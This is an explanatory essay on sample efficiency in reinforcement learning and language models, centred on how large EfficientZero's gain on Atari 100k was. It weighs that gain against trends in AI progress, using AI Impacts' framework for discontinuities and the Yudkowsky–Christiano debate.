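# Gains in sample efficiency, the pace of AI progress, and whether large wins remain

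## What sample efficiency is and why gains in it are disputed evidence

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how little data a learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. Machines have usually needed far more data than people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, played 21 million games during training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many. AI forecasters disagree about what to conclude when a new method suddenly narrows this gap.

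Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines a method's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. If an old method needs four million samples and a new one needs one million, the new method has a data multiplier of four, because the old one needs four times as much data to match it. One could instead compare scores at a fixed amount of data, but the results would be hard to interpret, because doubling a score may be easy in one game and nearly impossible in another. Needing twice as much data for the same score, however, means half the efficiency in any game. Since sample efficiency depends on the task and score chosen, a method has no single value for it, and can be far more efficient than a rival at reaching a modest score but no better at reaching a high one.

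### Training and the loss formula

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number, N, of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction, a formula turns the error into a number called the loss, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter to reduce the loss slightly. Training repeats these steps.

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token. D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token.

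The computation that training takes follows from N and D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so about 2N operations. Working out the corrections costs roughly twice that again. The total is 6N operations per token, and for the whole run

$$C \approx 6ND$$

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

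How low the loss gets also depends on N and D, and in a surprisingly regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the added loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as the data grows. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the values as E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

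For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply, and ten times the data only about halves the third term. A better learning method can also reduce that term. If the method has a data multiplier of ten and nothing else changes, D tokens count as 10D. Chinchilla's loss would then fall from 1.94 to about 1.86, while the second term, the penalty for finite model size, would not change.

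### Three things a method can save

A new method can reduce the data needed to train a model, the computation needed to train it, or the computation needed each time someone uses it. People casually call all three "efficiency", which causes much of the confusion about results like EfficientZero.

Compute efficiency is how little computation training needs to reach a given level of performance. According to a newsletter post published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, researchers often measure a gain in it by the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training computation the old method would need to match the new one. Multiplying actual computation by that factor gives "effective compute", so a laboratory with a threefold gain and its old chips is in much the same position as one with three times the chips and the old method. The post's writer puts the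 gain from better algorithms and better data together at around 10 times a year, but this is a personal best guess, not an estimate by Epoch AI as a whole. The 80% range is 2 to 50, which is so wide that it is hard to say what an unusual year would look like.

Inference efficiency is how little computation it takes to run a model after training. An ordinary language model uses the 2N operations per token given above, so the computation depends on the model's size and not on how much text it was trained on.

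Since C ≈ 6ND, a method that halves the data should also halve the training computation if the model's size and the work per token stay the same, but often they don't. The simplest case is a change in model size. The loss formula gives 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the table shows what models of two other sizes would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training computation (operations) | Cost to run, per token (operations) |
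|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.75 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 560 billion |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| 8 billion | 26 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 16 billion |

Going from 70 to 280 billion parameters improves sample efficiency by cutting the data needed by almost half. But it also more than doubles the training computation and quadruples the computation needed to run the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needs far more data but by far the least computation to run. Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that larger models reach a given performance with fewer data points.

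The table's exact numbers deserve little trust, though the direction of the trade is much more reliable. Every row is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters and the longest run used about 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted runs exceed the fitted ones in size.

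Developers make this trade on purpose, and for years they mostly chose to give up sample efficiency. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues explain that Meta wanted a small model that is cheap to run. That makes sense while text is plentiful, but they also warn that high-quality human text is running short for the next generation of models. A laboratory that is short of text has reason to care much more about sample efficiency.

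### Learning by trial and error

EfficientZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm, not a language model. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems where no ready-made data set exists but where one can tell a good outcome from a bad one. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game. At each environment step, the agent receives the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns the next state and a number called the reward. In an Atari game, the reward comes from the score. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, so that it collects more reward over time. Each environment step is a sample, so sample efficiency means reaching a given score in few steps.

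Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data for reasons that have little to do with network size. The agent generates its training data by playing, and it plays badly at first, so most of its early data comes from a small, unrewarding part of the game. It has to try actions at random to find anything better. Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the algorithm has to determine which actions deserve credit. Each step also provides very little to learn from, because the reward is a single number, often zero.

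For a long time, sample efficiency hardly mattered to researchers setting records, because simulated games cost almost nothing to play. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, equivalent to 47.6 years of continuous play. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours. Scores could therefore rise year after year without any gain in sample efficiency.

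That approach fails outside a simulator, because robots are slow and break easily, and nobody can let a program make millions of mistakes on patients. Ye and colleagues name robotic manipulation and healthcare among the fields where a method is usable only if it performs well with few samples. This practical case for sample efficiency doesn't depend on any view about how soon very advanced AI will arrive.

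### The question Yudkowsky raised

In November 2021, Ye and colleagues released EfficientZero, which scored above human level on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. They reported that it used one five-hundredth as much data as DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, to reach similar performance.

The pseudonymous writer gwern (2021) shared the result in *EfficientZero*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and noted that some people had used poor sample efficiency on Atari as a reason to play down this whole line of research. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the need for so much data was one of the strongest arguments that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. She reasoned that if a few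 modifications could remove the problem on Atari, AGI might not need many more new ideas.

In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, asked the narrower question of how many frames the most data-efficient version of MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. The answer would give the data multiplier over the nearest predecessor, which is much more informative than the comparison with a program from 2015. He suggested that a large enough multiplier might refute a view he attributed to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk and AI forecasting. As he described that view, AGI will be developed later, when there are "no big wins left in AGI".

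The phrase is Yudkowsky's wording of an opponent's view, not a statement by Open Philanthropy, and he flagged it as his own interpretation. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who answered him over the following days, denied that EfficientZero refuted anything he believed. Christiano defended a claim about fields where many people are already at work, which is much weaker than saying that the big ideas have run out. Yudkowsky wrote only that the result could "potentially" count against the "current applicability" of the view. If the view concerns some later period, a big win in 2021 shows at most that the period had not yet begun. Yudkowsky put no number on "big", but a workable reading is a single idea whose multiplier is far above what the field usually gains in a year.

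If AI advances by many small gains, forecasters can extend past trends with some confidence, and governments will have warning before powerful systems arrive. If a single idea can still multiply what a given amount of data or computing power achieves, a small group might pull far ahead with little warning, and forecasts that extend past trends could be years too late.

The five-hundredfold figure does not show whether the jump was large, because researchers rarely designed the older programs to learn from few frames. As gwern pointed out, Atari researchers usually try to save time and computation instead, and DQN becomes much more sample-efficient just by training more often on frames it has already stored.

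A striking gain on one Atari test doesn't show whether there are many more large wins to find or whether they remain only in areas few people have explored.

Whether a large gain in sample efficiency would bring advanced AI sooner depends on whether a shortage of data is holding AI back, and on how much extra computation the gain requires.

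## EfficientZero: how it learned Atari games from two hours of play, and how large the gain was

EfficientZero is DeepMind's MuZero program with three additions. MuZero uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan or practise. Chess programs had planned ahead for decades, but their programmers supplied the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns what it needs for planning from play alone, so one algorithm could handle Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games.

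### How MuZero plans

MuZero has three neural networks. The representation network, h, turns recent screens, o, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s. The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, a, and predicts the reward, r, and the next hidden state. The prediction network, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, p, which gives each action a probability, and a value, v, which estimates the reward still to come.

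$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1},a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Applying g repeatedly predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, without playing it. The hidden state has to yield the right rewards, policies and values but doesn't have to resemble the screen, so the networks can ignore scenery that has no effect on the score.

Atari has 18 possible actions, which makes almost 1.9 million sequences of five actions, far too many to check at every move. MuZero examines only the promising ones, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In Atari it runs 50 simulations per search. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a path of actions, at every point taking the action with the highest value of

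$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average value of action a over earlier simulations. P(s,a) is the probability the prediction network assigns to that action, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c stays at about 1.25 in a search this small.

Suppose the search has tried "left" eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and "right" once, with a value of 0.4, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula gives 0.79 for left and 0.96 for right, so the next simulation goes right, even though left has the higher average value and probability. The formula gives rarely tried actions a bonus, which shrinks as the search tries them more.

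When a simulation reaches an action the search has not tried, g and f compute the new state with its reward and value, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 50 simulations, the actions' shares of visits usually form a better policy than the prediction network's own. MuZero picks its real move from these shares and trains the prediction network to reproduce them, so the next search starts from a better policy.

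The value estimate needs a training target as well. MuZero adds up the rewards, u, that it actually received over the next n steps, and then adds the search's value estimate, ν, for the position it had reached by then:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

### Reanalyze and SPR

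Ordinary MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that learns more from each frame by rerunning the tree search on stored games with the latest networks. Even a badly played game is useful, because the new search gives a better recommendation for every position in it. With 200 million frames, a hundredth as many, Reanalyze reached a median of 731% of the human score across the 57 games. The best earlier program trained on 200 million frames reached 431%, and ordinary MuZero reached 2,041%.

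Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on this variant, and "MuZero" in their results always means MuZero Reanalyze. The record for learning from two hours of play belonged to a different program, Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), from a university group. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues described it in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020).

SPR is model-free, which means it learns which actions lead to reward without planning ahead. It adds one training task to an improved version of DQN, which is to predict the hidden states up to five steps ahead from the current hidden state and the next few actions. This gives SPR a long list of numbers to learn from at every screen, even when the reward is zero. After 100,000 steps per game, its median score across 26 games was 41.5% of the human score, 55% better than the previous best. Schwarzer and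 colleagues reported that it beat human experts in seven of the games.

### The three additions

MuZero did poorly with 100,000 steps, and Ye and colleagues traced this to three problems.

The most serious problem was that the dynamics network had too little to learn from. Its only feedback came through rewards, values and policies. Rewards carry little information, and early value estimates are mostly noise. Once the next screen appears, however, the representation network can compute the hidden state that the dynamics network should have predicted. EfficientZero adds a term to the loss, the self-supervised consistency loss, that pushes the prediction toward this state, which contains at least a few hundred numbers. The idea is nearly the same as SPR's, but in EfficientZero the better predictions also improve the planning.

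A model could satisfy such a loss trivially by giving every screen the same hidden state. Training discourages this by adjusting only the prediction to match the actual state. Identical states would also make it impossible to predict rewards.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the added consistency loss worked as intended by training another network to redraw the game screen from hidden states. This network could redraw the current screen with or without the loss, but it could recover the basic picture from predicted future states only if the program had trained with the loss. Without it, MuZero's tree search had been planning with predictions that drifted away from the game.

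A second problem was the timing of rewards. When a Pong player fails to move toward the ball, the other side will clearly score, but the exact frame is hard to predict. MuZero's dynamics network has to predict the reward at each step, and its errors add up over a long path. The search only needs the discounted sum of rewards along the path, so EfficientZero predicts that sum, called the value prefix, directly. On a fixed set of Pong data, predicting each reward separately fitted the training data better, but predicting the value prefix gave a much smaller error on held-out data.

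The last problem was that stored games go out of date. They record the actions of an earlier, worse policy, so their rewards may be lower than the current policy would earn. This matters little when new games are constantly being added, but a program limited to 100,000 steps has to reuse old ones many times. EfficientZero's off-policy correction uses fewer recorded rewards from older games by lowering n, normally 5, in the formula for z above. A new tree search then estimates the value from that point on. In the game Up N Down, the correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

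Ye and colleagues then removed each addition in turn and retrained on all 26 games of Atari 100k, the test that allows 100,000 environment steps per game. Scores on it are human-normalized:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play therefore gets 0%, and a human tester who has had about two hours of practice gets 100%.

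| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the off-policy correction | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 56.2% | 22.7% |

Removing any one addition drops the median below the human level. The additions also strengthen each other. Removing them one at a time lowers the mean score by 102, 42 and 43 points, which together exceed the 134 points separating EfficientZero from MuZero. EfficientZero is therefore an awkward example of a large win from a single idea, because it combines three, and SPR had already shown that the most valuable one worked.

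### The scores and the conditions behind them

The reported scores differ between versions of the paper. The conference version by Ye and colleagues gives a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%. A revision from December 2021 gives 194.3% and 109.0%, averaged over three training runs. The runs varied a lot, and in Asterix one finished with about 15,000 points and another with 43,000. In both versions, the program beats the human testers on mean and median, which no earlier program had managed with so little play.

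Breakout and Demon Attack raise the mean considerably. They account for 43% of the total normalized score across 26 games, and the other 24 games average about 118%. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 406.5, compared with a human score of 30.5, for a normalized score of about 1,400%. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 games but fell far short in several others. In Private Eye, it scored 100, while the human score is almost 70,000. SPR did better than EfficientZero in seven games. Later papers, including *From Observations to Events* (2026), also report an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores so that games like Breakout don't dominate.

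Atari 100k also leaves out the games that are hardest to explore, so "human-level after two hours" holds for a selection of the easier Atari games. The best known of the omitted games is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must go a long way around a room and time a jump over a monster before earning any reward. A program that starts with random actions will almost never do that by luck, and predicting the next screen more accurately doesn't reveal where the reward is.

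EfficientZero needed modest hardware. Ye and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same design and settings throughout. Each network took seven hours to train on four graphics processors (GPUs), so training once on all 26 games would take about a week. The team reports that MuZero needed 64 of Google's TPU chips for 12 hours per game. *SpeedyZero* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later cut the training time by a factor of 14.5 while keeping sample efficiency at about EfficientZero's level. It reached human-level scores in 35 minutes, using 300,000 samples.

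### Why a score ratio is not a data gain

Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 170% and 180% higher than SPR's, or 2.7 and 2.8 times as high. Neither number measures how much data EfficientZero saves.

The ratio of two programs' scores can understate or overstate an improvement. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the best possible result is a win by 21, and EfficientZero's average was 20.6. A program that learned Pong from a tenth of the data could not score even 3% higher, despite the tenfold gain in sample efficiency. In Breakout, a player who rarely misses the ball keeps collecting points, so a moderate improvement in skill can multiply the score.

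The data multiplier avoids this. To find it for EfficientZero and MuZero, one would train MuZero until it matched EfficientZero's score and count the steps. Ye and colleagues stopped training every program at 100,000 steps, so nobody has that count, and the figures people cite are substitutes for it.

Some of them also mix up units. Each environment step repeats the chosen action for four frames, and the game runs at 60 frames per second.

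| Training budget per game | Environment steps | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.85 hours |
| DQN and MuZero Reanalyze | 50 million | 200 million | 39 days |
| Ordinary MuZero | 5 billion | 20 billion | 10.6 years |

These budgets count only play in the real game, and leave out everything the tree search works through inside the model.

EfficientZero learned from 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, while MuZero used 200 million frames, 500 times as many. Yudkowsky first described the 100,000 steps as frames, which would make the ratio 2,000. Even the ratio of 500 overstates how much less data EfficientZero needs to reach the same score, because MuZero Reanalyze used its 200 million frames to reach 731% of the human score and would have passed EfficientZero's level much earlier. Yudkowsky himself noted that MuZero seemed to have reached a higher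 level.

The 500-fold comparison with DQN is sounder because the scores are similar. DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same 26 games. But 500 is still probably too high. If DQN came close to its final score halfway through training, EfficientZero's advantage at that score would be 250-fold. And gwern estimated that training DQN more often on its stored frames would give about a tenfold gain, which would reduce the advantage from 500-fold to about 50-fold.

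### The estimate of 3.8

Gwern compared EfficientZero with its closest relative, MuZero Reanalyze, by reading their mean scores off a graph (about 190% and 50%) and dividing them to get 3.8. He expressed this ratio as 760,000 frames for MuZero against 200,000 for EfficientZero. The correct budget for EfficientZero is 400,000 frames, so the MuZero estimate should be about 1.5 million, but the ratio doesn't change.

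This is again a ratio of scores, and it equals the data multiplier only if MuZero's score rises in proportion to its data. gwern thought it roughly does, because the programs still seemed to be on the early, nearly straight part of their learning curves, but he called the result a guess. Dividing the published scores the same way gives a range of answers.

| EfficientZero compared with | Ratio of means | Ratio of medians |
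|---|---|---|
| MuZero Reanalyze | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| SPR | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Gwern's method gives 3.4 when it uses MuZero's exact mean, 56.2%. The comparison with SPR is more relevant to how far EfficientZero raised the record, and it gives a smaller number.

How much the straight-line assumption matters depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that MuZero's score grows as a power of its data, D:

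$$\text{score} \propto D^{p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{data multiplier} = (\text{score ratio})^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the score ratio of 3.4 is also the data multiplier. If returns diminish, with p = 0.5, the multiplier is about 11. If MuZero learns slowly at first and then speeds up, with p = 1.5, it is only 2.3.

MuZero Reanalyze's two published results give a rough estimate of p. Its mean score was 56% after 400,000 frames and 2,169% after 200 million, so the score was 39 times as high with 500 times the data. A power curve through those two points has p ≈ 0.59 and implies a multiplier of about 8. That multiplier is also uncertain, because the results come from different sets of games and different implementations, and the larger run used much bigger networks. But it suggests that 3.8 is more likely too low than too high. Christiano also suspected that the true gain was above four, though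 he did not think a fourfold gain in a year would be very different from the gains of previous years.

The gain also varies widely between games, which a single multiplier doesn't show. Atari learning curves often flatten out, and where MuZero's levels off below EfficientZero's score, no amount of data would let it reach that score. In the seven games where SPR scored higher, EfficientZero's multiplier over SPR is below one.

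The baseline could also be too weak. Ye and colleagues ran their own implementation of MuZero with the settings they had chosen for EfficientZero, and DeepMind had not designed MuZero for two hours of play. Tuning MuZero for that amount of play might well have raised its score above 56%, which would lower the multiplier.

The size of the gain also depends on how much data is available. Ye and colleagues found that with plenty of data, the consistency loss still sped up training considerably, but the value prefix helped mainly early on and the off-policy correction was unnecessary. A multiplier measured at two hours of play would probably be smaller at two hundred hours.

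A gain in sample efficiency of between 3 and 10 times over MuZero Reanalyze fits all of this evidence. Training MuZero for one or two million steps per game, to see where its learning curves cross EfficientZero's, would narrow the range and take fairly little compute.

### DeepMind's parallel result and the record since 2021

Within days of EfficientZero's release, a DeepMind team published *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. Its first author, Ankesh Anand, had been one of the two lead authors of SPR. The team also added self-supervised prediction to MuZero Reanalyze, but tested it on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically so a program can't succeed by memorizing a level.

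Gwern estimated from the learning curves that the improved version was about five times as sample-efficient as plain MuZero. That figure is hard to interpret because, with a fixed set of 500 training levels, the main obstacle is a shortage of levels rather than frames. With unlimited levels, the normalized score rose by only 37%, from 0.68 to 0.93. Still, two teams got a substantial gain from the same kind of addition at the same time, on different games, so EfficientZero's result is unlikely to have been a fluke of Atari 100k. It also means that anyone who knew both SPR and MuZero could have come up with the idea.

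*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a group that included several of EfficientZero's developers, extended the method to tasks such as simulated robot control, where actions are continuous quantities rather than a choice among buttons. The new program did better than DreamerV3, a widely used general-purpose model-based program, on 50 of 66 tasks. On Atari 100k, *EfficientZero V2* reports a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, with fewer simulations per search than the original. That median means the program beat the human score in at least half of the games.

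The record median score rose much less between 2021 and 2024 than in the year before. It went from 41.5% with SPR to between 109% and 116% with EfficientZero, and V2 added 13 to 20 points. These score differences have the faults described above, and many games have little room left for higher scores, so the data multiplier of V2 over EfficientZero could be larger than the scores suggest.

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. It described BBF, a 2023 model-free program that periodically resets parts of its network, as the other notable recent result. Research on the benchmark has continued in 2026, and much of it builds on the programs above. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) extends SPR's approach, mainly for control tasks, and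 *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with an ensemble method. The combination scored 1,205 in Alien, compared with 1,092 for BBF alone, and 292 in Amidar, compared with 214.

Newer programs do not beat EfficientZero (2021) in every game. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 17 for its own method, also called NASDAQ, and 10 for DreamerV3, while EfficientZero scored over 400. In Boxing, NASDAQ scored 75 and DreamerV3 82, against EfficientZero's 44. The game-by-game tables in *NASDAQ* and the ensemble paper do not include EfficientZero V2, so they do not show whether anyone has beaten its overall score since mid-2025.

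## When a jump counts as a break in the trend, and how much one jump shows

Whether EfficientZero's gain of between 3 and 10 times over MuZero Reanalyze is large depends on how fast the field was already improving. A threefold gain is a normal year's progress in a field that triples its efficiency every year, but it is far above the trend in a field that improves by 5% a year. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for evidence about the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

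### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation for each new record on a measure:

$$\text{discontinuity in years} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend all at once has no discontinuity.

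*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example from suspension bridges. The record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at the old rate.

Efficiency in AI tends to multiply each year instead of rising by a fixed amount. If a field improves g times a year, then n years improve it gⁿ times. Setting gⁿ equal to the size of the jump, J, and solving for n gives

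$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}$$

A tenfold gain equals 3.3 years of progress in a field that improves twofold a year, and one year of progress in a field that improves tenfold a year. The gain's lead over the trend is that number of years minus the years since the last record.

The hard part is choosing the past rate, and AI Impacts leaves much of that choice to judgment. Its researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they don't assess a record with fewer than two earlier points. They call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Almost any new point will miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data, so they call a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

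Whether a jump counts as a break in the trend can depend entirely on which curve is used for the earlier data. The *SS Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend through the Royal Navy's largest ships. But the percentage growth rate of those ships had been rising, so their sizes followed something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

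### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in areas from ship size to chess programs. Ten events produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in at least one trend. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps.

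On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, yet 14% of all progress came from such jumps. These figures are consistent because a jump that happens once in a thousand years and delivers more than a century of progress accounts for roughly a tenth of the total or more. Someone who watched one of these trends for a decade would almost certainly see no such jump, and could still badly misjudge where the progress comes from.

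AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Sempere (2020, *A prior for technological discontinuities*) tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He judged from brief reading that 12 of them had a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be about 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample. A commenter from AI Impacts thought even Sempere's figure might be too high, because entries such as robotics cover many technologies and so have many chances to include a jump.

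These base rates are less useful for AI because AI moves so fast. In a field that improves 2.8-fold a year, a gain made in one year would have to be about 90,000-fold to count as even a ten-year discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and drew much of the field into deep learning, doesn't qualify, because Grace found it only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AI Impacts' counts leave out jumps of three or four years, which could matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare for advanced AI.

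Two of the patterns in the data bear on Atari. The 16 trends that concerned features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Skill at Atari after two hours of play is closer to a feature than to a measure of how useful or capable AI is overall, so a jump in it is less surprising and less informative. Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Of the 15 trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, 14 did so at least once at the same moment as a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a real break in a trend is a reason to expect more fast progress soon after, but record scores on Atari 100k rose much more slowly in the three years after EfficientZero than in the year before it.

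### The Atari gains in years

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero in a chat from the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. In reply, Christiano accepted gwern's estimate of a fourfold gain for the sake of argument, and guessed that the year before had brought a twofold gain and the year before that a fourfold one. He wrote that this sequence was not "mindblowing" on his view.

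The two earlier gains combine to an eightfold gain over two years, or about 2.8 times a year. At that pace, a fourfold gain would take about 1.3 years. If EfficientZero's fourfold gain took one year, it arrived about four months early.

Christiano's history consists of guesses, but Dorner estimated the pace independently. He collected learning curves published up to 2020 for the full set of 57 Atari games and found that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program's score the newer ones had to match. His figures come from much longer training than two hours a game, so they can be used to check Christiano's pace but can't replace it.

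| Size of jump | Years at 2.8 times a year (Christiano) | Years if efficiency doubles every 10 months (Dorner, fastest) | Years if efficiency doubles every 18 months (Dorner, slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10x | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 100x | 4.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 2,000x | 7.3 | 9.1 | 16.4 |

The last row is the ratio Yudkowsky's first message implied, before anyone had distinguished frames from steps. Even a 2,000-fold gain in one year would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at Christiano's pace, but would easily exceed it at Dorner's slowest.

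If the gain was 3 to 10 times, the range that fits the evidence, whether EfficientZero broke the trend depends heavily on the period over which the gain is measured. MuZero came out in November 2019, two years before EfficientZero. If the gain over MuZero took those two years, a fourfold improvement is a doubling each year, and EfficientZero came eight months late by Christiano's pace. A tenfold gain would have come about two months early. Yudkowsky also used the two-year period once the fourfold estimate had been raised, and called 4x over two years "standard software improvement speed". At Dorner's slowest pace, however, a tenfold gain over the same two years would still be three years early, which is a long time in AI.

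Whether the latest gain counts as a jump also depends on the baseline. SPR, not MuZero, held the record for two hours of play before EfficientZero, and Christiano pointed out that if other programs were better than MuZero, some of the latest gain belongs to the year before. If SPR was 1.5 times as sample-efficient as MuZero, which is about what their scores suggest, the successive gains become 4x, 3x and 2.7x. The total is still 32-fold, but the earlier pace rises to about 3.5 times a year. At that pace, the final gain is worth less than ten months of progress, so it is no longer a jump.

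A record can also jump because people have started to care about it. Dorner reports that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient at low amounts of data when researchers retuned it. Most of the gain came from extra training on stored frames, which gwern described for DQN. The gain required no new idea, and it was larger than gwern's estimate for EfficientZero.

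The size of a jump also depends on the measure. SPR raised the record median score on Atari 100k by about 15 percentage points, and EfficientZero by about 75, five times as much. Measured as a ratio, EfficientZero's gain equaled only a little more than two gains like SPR's in a row. Christiano also compared EfficientZero's improvement with the previous one game by game. He found a large and clearly faster-than-trend improvement in only about eight games, though he did not take that as evidence that the overall progress was small.

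The size of a jump often depends on the metric in AI Impacts' cases too. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous jump in the speed of sending a 140-character message, but it was so slow per word that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

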